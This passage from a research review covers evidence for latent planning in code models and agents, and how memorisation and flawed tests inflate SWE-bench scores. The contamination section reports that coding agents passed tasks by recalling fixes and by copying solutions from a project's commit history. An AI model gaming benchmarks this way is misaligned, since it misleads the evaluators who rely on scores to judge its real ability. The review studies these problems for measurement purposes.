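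Later work that found a connection with code relied on a way of making activations easier to interpret. A single number in a model's activations usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a much longer list with only a few entries active at once. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line of verse. Researchers can then suppress or strengthen a feature while the model runs and see how the output changes.

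Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, removed features one at a time from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next prediction. Features with unusually high or low ratios were more often related to code and other formal text than features with ratios in between. Strengthening features with high ratios also made the model write more code. Their explanation is that pre-caching helps with formal work such as keeping track of a program's structure.

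Rofin and colleagues' next experiment, however, gives evidence against planning in code. They trained a simple mapping that used the activations at one token to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features with relatively more influence on later predictions contributed less to this mapping than other features. The researchers take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning. A model can prepare for later tokens without planning them. For example, it can keep count of open brackets without having selected the tokens that will follow.

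### A rhyme chosen in advance

More specific evidence came in March 2025 from a study of poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

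Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to write most of the second line without planning a rhyme, then choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like", because the line was leading to a comparison with a rabbit. In another test, the researchers suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a feature for "green", taken from a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

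To test whether the result held beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it had originally written about a peaceful night. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow gives a reason to mention the colour. Other successes show less preparation. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to the last word.

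This is good evidence that a language model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but it reveals little about how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and they don't know whether the model had no plan in the others or their method missed it. Across all kinds of prompt, the method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of those they tried. Planning is also unusually easy to look for in poetry, because researchers can use the rhyme to identify which later word matters and where the model might choose it, and code has no such marker.

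### Two criteria for a plan in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rabbit example into a general test and applied it to programming. They tested the pretrained-only base version of Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. Rofin and colleagues later studied the same small model.

Suppose the model is about to write one token and will write a certain other token later. To count as planning for the later token, a feature that is active before either of them must meet two criteria:

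- **Future-token encoding.** The feature must represent the later token. Each feature adds a fixed pattern of numbers, w, to the activations. If the researchers convert w directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary, the later token must be near the top, which in their examples means the top ten.
- **Precursor influence.** The feature must affect the route as well as the destination. The researchers subtract αw from the activations, where α sets the strength, and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the later token must change, and the later token must disappear from the output.

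A feature that meets the first criterion but has an effect only just before the later token counts as improvisation. The researchers record "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the feature may only be responding to it there. They also record "can't say" if suppressing the feature makes the model produce nonsense, because the intervention may have damaged the model rather than removed a plan.

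Testing every feature at every token would take millions of runs for each prompt. Nainani and colleagues therefore narrow the search in stages:

1. Find the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction for the next token when all others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and token.
2. Keep those that represent some later token, and group the ones that occur at the same place and point to the same later token. A group has about 50 members on average.
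3. Suppress each group as a whole at several strengths, and check for precursor influence.
4. For groups that pass, work backwards to find the earliest point at which suppression still removes the later token.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token to identify improvisation.

The tasks were the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a public collection of short Python exercises.

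One exercise asks for the largest number that can be made from a list of digits, so that [4, 5, 6, 1] gives 6541. The model normally begins with `digits.sort()` and then joins the digits from largest to smallest. Just before it writes "digits", a feature for "sort" is already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with `max_num = 0` instead and wrote a loop that finds the largest single digit. That program returns 6 for the same list and fails the tests.

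The change from "digits" to "max_num" is more informative than the drop in "sort", which was almost certain to follow from suppressing a feature that promotes "sort". "Digits" is an ordinary word to write at that point, yet the model stopped writing it once it was no longer going to sort. The plan reached only a very short distance ahead, though, since "sort" comes almost immediately after "digits". In another exercise, the plan reached eight tokens ahead. The model had to sort pairs by their second element, and it wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify element 1 (Python counts from zero). With the feature for "1" suppressed, it closed the bracket instead and sorted the pairs in the default way.

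A third example is less convincing. Nainani and colleagues report that, when asked for a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model planned the "2" in the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 as early as the word "find". A transformer cannot look ahead in its input, so at "find" the model had not yet processed the words "nth tetrahedral number", and nothing it computed there could be a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did replace the formula with a wrong recursive one, perhaps because the intervention left a signal against "2" that affected later computation. The model may still have planned the formula at a later token, but the example shows that a feature can meet both criteria without being a plan.

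Of the 60 tasks, the method classified 24, with 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues then gave those 24 tasks to the base model:

| Tasks, by what the instruction-tuned model did | Solved by the instruction-tuned model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The middle column is perfect because the researchers kept only tasks that this model solved. The base model's six failures were all on planning tasks. If the failures were spread at random over the 24 tasks, this would happen about one time in 80, so the difference is probably real. The reason is less clear, because tasks that involve planning may simply be harder, and a weaker model would then do worse on them whether or not it planned.

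The base model did have some plans. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. On the digits exercise, it planned to use "max" and never sorted, much like the instruction-tuned model when its "sort" feature was suppressed. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice among plans rather than creating planning from nothing.

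The 36 unclassified tasks make it impossible to say what share of the model's programming involves planning. They are also a biased sample, because the rule about tokens in the prompt excludes much of what matters in code. A programmer planning a function mostly plans to use names, brackets and keywords that are already in the code. In one exercise, suppressing "for" broke the expression the model was writing and met both criteria, but "for" was in the prompt, so the researchers recorded "can't say". The true share of planning could therefore be much higher than 13 in 60, or lower if other cases resemble the tetrahedral one.

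The results also come from one very small model. It switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next, and the researchers found no rule for when it did which. Given the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so this model improvised on the task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned.

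### Planning in larger models

That contrast suggests that planning may depend on model size. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on open Qwen-3 models. They looked inside five models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and tested only the behaviour of a sixth with 32 billion. Ameisen had also worked on the rhyme study. Their definition of latent planning has two parts. In forward planning, the model's representation of a later word leads it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also leads it to write a context in which the word fits.

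The second condition rules out many cases that would pass the first. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it does not need to work backwards from the city.

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", because the next word is "accountant", while for a description of a therapist it should write "a". Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an".

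All the models did well when the answer was "a", which is the more common article. The two smallest wrote "a" every time. The 4-billion and 8-billion models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion model got more than 80% of them. The middle-sized models usually supplied the intended noun when the researchers gave them the correct article, so their errors don't seem to come from failing to work out the noun. In a similar test with numbers of animals, small models correctly computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

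In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into features that promoted "an". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the middle-sized models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default and needs a plan only to write "an". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features also had little effect.

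Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" directly, which could happen without planning because the two words often occur together. When they strengthened the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through the intermediate features for the article.

An article comes only one word before its noun. To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen returned to couplets, using 985 first lines written by a Qwen model. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels alone count, as in "craze" and "page". Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, it showed little sign of a plan when it started the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the sound it had to match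 from the end of the first line.

They also tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and injecting those for a different sound. In the larger models, the new sound determined the rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. If the models also planned backwards, the words in the new second line should lead up to the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the line's last word and asked the model to supply one, with the intervention still in place. The model found a matching word no more often than it did with the original line, so the new wording did not lead up to the rhyme.

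Some larger models seemed to plan over short phrases. A feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features during ordinary stories, the larger models more often produced a whole phrase that suited the word. But these features appeared in a small minority of couplets, and the result depended on how strongly the researchers intervened.

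Planning therefore increased with size in this family, with forward planning ahead of backward planning, but even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several words ahead. Why Claude 3.5 Haiku did better is unclear, because the models differ in training as well as size, and the two studies used different tests of whether the words in a line lead up to its ending.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, its next prediction still starts from the correct "an" in the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which should make planning more useful. If this is right, the long reinforcement learning that coding agents go through, in which tests check their code, should encourage latent planning, and small models may be a poor guide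 to what agents do. The suggestion is plausible, but Hanna and Ameisen did not test it.

### Probes on coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) moved from single lines and short functions to agents working on real software. They ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, in a simple agent loop on two sets of software repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks in Python) and SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks in several languages). With up to ten attempts per task, they collected 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. A step is one model response and the result of its tool call.

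They saved every version of the program that an agent produced and checked whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the task's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than the original program, and whether it broke any test that had passed before. They then trained probes to predict these four results from the model's activations. No task appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing how a particular task had turned out.

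They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It has a simple meaning. Take one random moment at which the program is correct and another at which it is not. AUC is the probability that the probe gives the higher score to the first:

AUC = P(score when correct > score when incorrect).

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. AUC measures how well a probe ranks cases, so an AUC of 0.83 does not mean that the probe is right 83% of the time. The table gives each probe's best result across the layers tested.

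| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes all the tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed before | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

When Silva and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, the scores fell to about 0.5. Probes trained to predict correctness on one set of tasks also worked on the other, with somewhat lower scores. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the program works.

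The probe in the first row, which predicts whether code compiles, may have mostly learned to recognise the programming language, since programs fail to compile more often in some languages than in others. On SWE-bench Pro, it did almost as well with Laguna's first layer (0.76) as with the best layer (0.78), although the first layer has done very little processing. When the researchers applied it to SWE-bench Verified, where all the tasks are in Python, it fell close to chance. The probes for correctness seem less likely to have this problem, since they did worst on the first layer and best on the middle ones.

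Silva and colleagues next trained probes to predict properties of the program k steps later, for k up to 50. When the probes used Laguna's activations to predict whether the program would pass all the tests, their AUC started at about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60. Silva and colleagues call the distance over which such predictions beat chance the agent's "latent programming horizon" and estimate it at roughly 25 steps.

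A score of 0.55 is barely better than guessing, and part of the horizon may have little to do with foresight. Agents spend most of their steps reading files and running commands, and the median run contained only two edits. Suppose an agent edits the program at steps 20 and 45. At step 22, a probe that detects only the program's current state would correctly answer a question about the program 15 steps later, because nothing changes in between. At step 10, a question about step 35 depends on an edit the agent has not made yet. Only cases like this test whether the activations contain information about future edits.

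Even there, the probe may be detecting how difficult the task is. An agent with an easy repair to make will probably have a working program in 25 steps, and also in 50. This would explain why the scores level off above chance instead of continuing to fall. Silva and colleagues cite work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who could predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because it also removes any link between difficulty and success. A better control would compare moments within the same task, or give a second probe only the task description and the number of steps so far.

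A more basic objection, which also applied to Jin and Rinard's probes, is that the model may not use the information a probe can read. Hanna and Ameisen add that a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but needs no plan. They also tested the objection on a case that other researchers had presented as planning. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. They then replaced all those activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had relied on what the probe was reading, that animal should have appeared in the first story. It did in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal did not change.

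The same could be true of coding agents. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this, writing "Decodability is not causality", and leave the causal experiment to future work. It would involve pushing the activations in the direction that a probe associates with correct code and checking whether the agent's next edit changes. They mention that Tahimic and Cheng found a similar direction that models need for writing correct code, but that work did not involve an agent making a long series of edits.

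Even a causal result would not show a plan as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because an agent could represent whether its program will pass the tests without representing what it will write next. To show that an agent had a latent plan, researchers would need to find a representation of something specific it was going to write, such as a new function or a change to a particular file, and then show that this representation shaped the edits leading up to it.

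### Plans for familiar tasks

The causal studies refute the idea that code models choose each token without taking later ones into account. Gemma wrote "digits" partly because it was going to sort them. But the studies don't settle the dispute about training data, because recall can also involve looking ahead. Someone reciting a poem from memory often has the rhyme in mind before reaching the end of the line. If Gemma had learned from its training data that people solve the digits problem by sorting, a "sort" feature could become active early and guide the code in the way Nainani and colleagues observed.

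All these studies used familiar kinds of tasks. MBPP had been public since 2021, and Nainani and colleagues chose it partly because Gemma's training data contained many programming tasks. They also kept only exercises the model could already solve. Hanna and Ameisen deliberately chose tasks that models had probably encountered in pretraining. The repairs Silva and colleagues used are closer to real work, but they come from established software projects in widely used languages. Finding a latent plan on such tasks does not show that the model could form one when the usual solution no longer applies.

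None of these studies combined the search for plans with the altered tasks of 2023, which could show whether a model takes its plan from a familiar problem or adapts it to a new one. The digits exercise, for example, could ask for the largest number that can be formed by deleting one digit and leaving the others in order, so that sorting would be a mistake. If the "sort" feature still became active and led the model to write the old program, the plan would have come from the familiar problem. If the model represented the deletion before writing it, and suppressing that representation changed the code leading up to the deletion, the model would have adapted its plan to the new problem.

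## Mid-2025 to mid-2026: how much of a test score is recall

The repair tasks that Silva and colleagues used in their probing experiments came from SWE-bench and a successor, SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 problems that people had reported on GitHub for 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. A coding agent receives the report, which GitHub calls an issue, and a copy of the project from just before the human fix. It must change the code so that two groups of hidden tests pass. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and catches changes that break something else.

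One Django issue, for example, is that usernames can end in a line break. A human fixed it by changing the end of two text patterns from `$` to `\Z`, which doesn't allow the line break.

Some of the original problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Most developers came to report their models' scores on this set.

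All of this material is public, so a model's training data may include the issue, the discussion below it, the tests and the release notes that announce the fix. It may also include many copies of the corrected file, because later versions of the project usually keep the correction.

### Naming a file without seeing the project

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. They asked the models which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the human fix.

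For comparison, they used 200 SWE-bench problems outside the Verified set, 217 mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models. The columns marked "no path" leave out issues that mention a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the issues | o3, all | o3, no path | Claude Opus 4, all | Claude Opus 4, no path |
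|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 56% | 42% |

A model can get such an answer right without recalling it from training data. Many issues include an error message that names the file, although the "no path" columns remove most of those. A programmer who knows Django could also guess that a problem with usernames belongs in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` without having seen the fix. The scores of around 50% on other projects suggest that models can often make this kind of guess. The engineers who selected the Verified set also favoured clear descriptions, which may explain why models score higher on it than on the rest of SWE-bench.

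These explanations account less well for the drop of 17 to 20 points between Verified and newer issues from the same projects. Newer issues may be harder to locate, but models would show such a drop if they remembered particular issues. Liang and colleagues also argue that models are biased towards the 12 projects as a whole. Their figures give little support for this, since four of the ten models did better on other projects than on newer issues from the 12, four did worse, and two did equally well.

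In another test, they deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the human version. For Claude Opus 4, this was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. Finally, they showed models only the lines just before a changed passage in Verified. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. This last result is harder to interpret because some changes are short enough to guess, and there was no comparison with newer issues.

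The tests show that models remember parts of SWE-bench, but not how much this helps a coding agent, which can search the project for the file anyway.

### Hidden tests that reward memory

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the set it had created. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the Django username problem, reproduced its description and fix, including the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from another project's fix, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a third problem. OpenAI published these as examples and did not report how often such recall occurred.

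OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 Verified problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required details that were not in the issue. In one problem, for instance, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used a different function name would fail.

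Recall is especially useful on such problems because it can supply the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

The audit also allows a rough estimate of the highest score possible without recall. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, were found to be flawed. A perfect programmer with no memory of the projects would fail all of these and score about 84%. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because a lucky guess might solve some of them, or somewhat lower, because there may be flawed problems outside the 138. Near this limit, a higher score is as likely to come from better recall as from better programming.

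OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark meant to be more realistic, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested change. For example, one task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

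OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers flagged 34.1% of the tasks. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests were too easy to pass. That leaves about 25% with faults that could make a correct solution fail, so a score much above 75% from correct solutions alone would be surprising. Models must have passed some of these tasks by guessing what the tests required, remembering it or finding it somewhere.

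According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June 2026 because models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes. Such copying inflates scores without any recall from training. The firm switched to a test called DeepSWE. OpenAI named no replacement and called for new tests written by experienced developers.

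*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a test of this kind from November. Engineers wrote 100 new change requests for real projects, and 76 of them remain private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores can't be compared with those on Verified to estimate recall, because Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult and gave partial credit. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that public rankings include their checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems.

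### Recall in different words

Most of these checks for contamination look for matching text, so they miss functional memorisation, where a model writes code that behaves like code in its training data but is worded differently. The ideal way to detect it would be to train a large model twice, with and without one function in the training data, but that would cost far too much. Meeus and colleagues instead compared saved copies of the same models from before and after a later stage of training. Most of their results come from OLMo-3, whose training data is public.

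They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data used in that later stage. Another language model kept the 7 to 10% with distinctive logic, such as a company's pricing rules. The earlier and later copies of OLMo-3 were each given a function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, but not the description of what the function should do. For each function, a coding agent then prepared ten inputs, ran the original and both completions on them, and compared all observable behavior, including returned values, error messages and changes to files.

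The later copy's version counted as functional memorisation if it matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs and the earlier copy's version did not. The later copy's version also had to score below 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, with the highest rates in Rust and C. The rate in two other models was 0.3 to 0.5%. Meeus and colleagues found that a text comparison would have missed 92% of all the functions flagged by running the code.

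One example is a C function that identifies the brand of a credit card from its first two digits. The later copy of OLMo-3 wrote a version with almost no text in common with the original (BLEU 0.01), but it gave the same result on 9 of 10 inputs. The earlier copy's version matched on none. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it appears, because card prefixes are public knowledge and a programmer who knew them would write an equivalent function. The original also wrongly treats every card starting with 34 to 37 as American Express, which uses only 34 and 37. Meeus and colleagues describe the model's version as using 34 and 37. If so, the model followed the real rule instead of copying the mistake, which suggests that it had learned about card numbers from more than this one function.

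A second example is more convincing. The later copy was given only the first line of a function that calculates a sales commission from a city and a sales volume, and it produced rates for the Bulgarian cities of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. Its rates for Varna were 4.5%, 7.5%, 10% and 13%, the same as in the training data. The earlier copy invented rates for American cities. Nobody could work out the Bulgarian rates from the prompt, so the later copy must have learned them in training.

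OLMo-3 may not have learned the commission rules from a single file, since the training data contained several differently written programs with similar rules. Python functions that the model reproduced in different words had an average of 83 close equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. When a model has seen the same rule dozens of times in different code, there is little difference between remembering the programs and learning the rule.

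The rates do not measure how much of a model's everyday code is memorised, because the researchers deliberately prompted it with the beginnings of distinctive functions from its training data. They could overstate memorisation, because the later copy had seen more code in general and may have become a better programmer, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. They could also understate it, because some of the code had already appeared in earlier training, and a function that both copies remembered would not count.

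### Measuring sensitivity to rewording

For most models, researchers have neither the training data nor a suitable earlier copy. Djiré and colleagues therefore looked for signs of memorisation in how quickly a model's performance falls when the wording of a task changes. They define a model's memorisation advantage as

|p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|,

where x is an input from the training data, y is the continuation that followed it there, and x′ is a similar input the model has not seen. Without the training data, they can't calculate this directly. They estimate it by changing each input in five increasing steps. For tasks described in English, they paraphrase the description, and for tasks that start from code, they replace more and more variable names with random ones. If s_k is the average quality of a model's answers at step k, with s_0 for the original wording, then

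sensitivity = the largest value of s_k − s_{k+1}.

Suppose one model's answer quality goes 0.90, 0.88, 0.35, 0.33, 0.31, 0.30, while another's goes 0.90, 0.78, 0.66, 0.54, 0.42, 0.30. Both lose 0.60 overall, but the first model's sudden drop, which is the expected sign of memorisation, gives it a sensitivity of 0.53, compared with 0.12 for the second.

They tested eight open code models on 19 public sets of problems and found large differences between tasks:

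| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Describing code in English | below 0.3 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Repairing bugs in Defects4J | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Repairing bugs in the other sets | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Finding security flaws in CVEFixes | below 0.1 |
| Finding security flaws in the other sets | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Sensitivity also varied between models. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most sets. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so here the measure detected a known case of exposure. The training data also included the CodeContests problems, but StarCoder showed no comparable peak on them, so exposure does not always lead to high sensitivity.

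The low sensitivity scores for Defects4J and CVEFixes were surprising because researchers had long suspected that models knew these sets from training. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to generalise from them, or that a model that has seen many copies of a problem may recognise it even after considerable rewording. A model that does badly on every version of a problem will also have low sensitivity, because its performance has little room to fall. High scores are ambiguous too, since a steep fall can also come from a gap in knowledge. The measure can point to places worth checking for memorisation, but it can't show how much memorisation contributes to a benchmark score.

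### What memory adds to a score

A model may remember the solution to a problem it could have solved anyway, so the share of a test it remembers can overstate how much recall raised its score. Suppose a model remembers the solutions to 100 of a test's 500 problems. It solves 90 of those and 240 of the other 400, for a total of 330, or 66%. If it could have solved 60 of the 100 without remembering them, its score without recall would be 300 out of 500, or 60%. Recall would then have added 6 percentage points, although the model remembered a fifth of the test.

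In general,

inflation = r × (p − q),

where r is the share of problems the model remembers, p is its success rate on those problems, and q is what its success rate on the same problems would be without memory. In the example, this is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06. If the remembered problems were easy and q were 0.8, the inflation would be only 2 points. If they were problems like the one that required `get_annotation`, and q were 0.1, it would be 16. Counting remembered solutions gives an estimate of r but says nothing about q.

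Estimating q requires the same problems in a form that the model is less likely to recognise. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Codex) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The programs still behaved the same way and contained the same bugs.

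| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of leaked solutions. New names lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

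To check whether disguising a project simply makes it harder to understand, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems from after its release. It solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This suggests that the drop on Verified came from a loss of familiarity, although the check involved one model that solved only 19 problems. The newer problems may also be harder, as they were in the cutoff-date tests on contest problems, so the whole gap between 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the newer problems should not be attributed to recall.

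Familiarity with a project also includes more than remembering a fix. In one Django problem, an agent took 37 steps to find and repair the bug in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, but it submitted the same repair both times. In the original project, it knew which names to search for. An experienced Django developer has the same advantage, which is useful in real work on Django but would not help with a company's private code. The drop in the table therefore reflects the loss of some useful knowledge as well as of remembered solutions. It may also understate recall, because a model could recognise a bug under new names.

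These figures suggest that the models' success on SWE-bench Verified does not come mainly from recalling particular solutions. They kept at least three quarters of their scores when the projects were disguised, and a model relying mainly on recall should have lost more. But the disguised projects still contained ordinary Python code and bugs, so a model that recombines familiar parts could also do well on them. The same problem arises with a C compiler that Claude wrote. Claude copied some design choices from existing compilers, but that doesn't show how it produced the rest.

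## October 2025 to March 2026: the C compiler and the dispute over the training distribution

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, a program that covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes it as about 8,000 lines of code, mostly in Python, that can train a simple chatbot for around $100. Shortly afterwards Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding agents had been little help with it because they "kept thinking I'm writing normal code, and I'm not."

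Karpathy's main example is code for training a model on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor computes adjustments to the model from different data, and the program must combine them to keep all eight copies of the model the same. The PyTorch library's standard component for this is Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy considered it unnecessary and wrote his own routine, but the coding models kept suggesting the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated library functions. In his view, they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things" on the internet.

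Agents did help Karpathy with a routine report and with a Rust rewrite of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. He didn't know Rust well, but he fully understood the Python version he already had, and he had tests to check the new one. He concluded that models are weak at "code that has never been written before".

The mistakes Karpathy describes lean towards common designs, as the recombination account predicts, but missing context could also explain them. If a model isn't told that someone left out a standard component on purpose, its absence looks like an oversight, and Karpathy doesn't say how much he had explained to the models. Patel asked why models should struggle when the techniques in nanochat had already appeared in papers. Karpathy answered that they know the techniques but can't fit them into his code, which has its own style and assumptions. If so, the models failed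 to combine parts they already had, which they should be good at if the recombination account is right.

Andrej Karpathy also had this experience with the models of 2025. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, reports that the interview with Karpathy opened with the claim that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. In 2026 Willison quoted Karpathy's more favourable judgement that OpenAI's best Codex model could work for an hour and "coherently restructure an entire code base".

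### Sixteen agents write a compiler

After nanochat, which was unusual code written mostly by hand, the next case in the dispute was a conventional kind of program that agents wrote almost alone. On 5 February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had set 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to work on a compiler.

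A C compiler translates a program written in C into instructions for a processor. It splits the text into tokens, builds a tree showing how they fit together, and converts the tree into an intermediate representation, a simpler language that doesn't depend on any particular processor. It improves the program in that form, then generates the instructions. An assembler and a linker turn those into a file that the computer can run.

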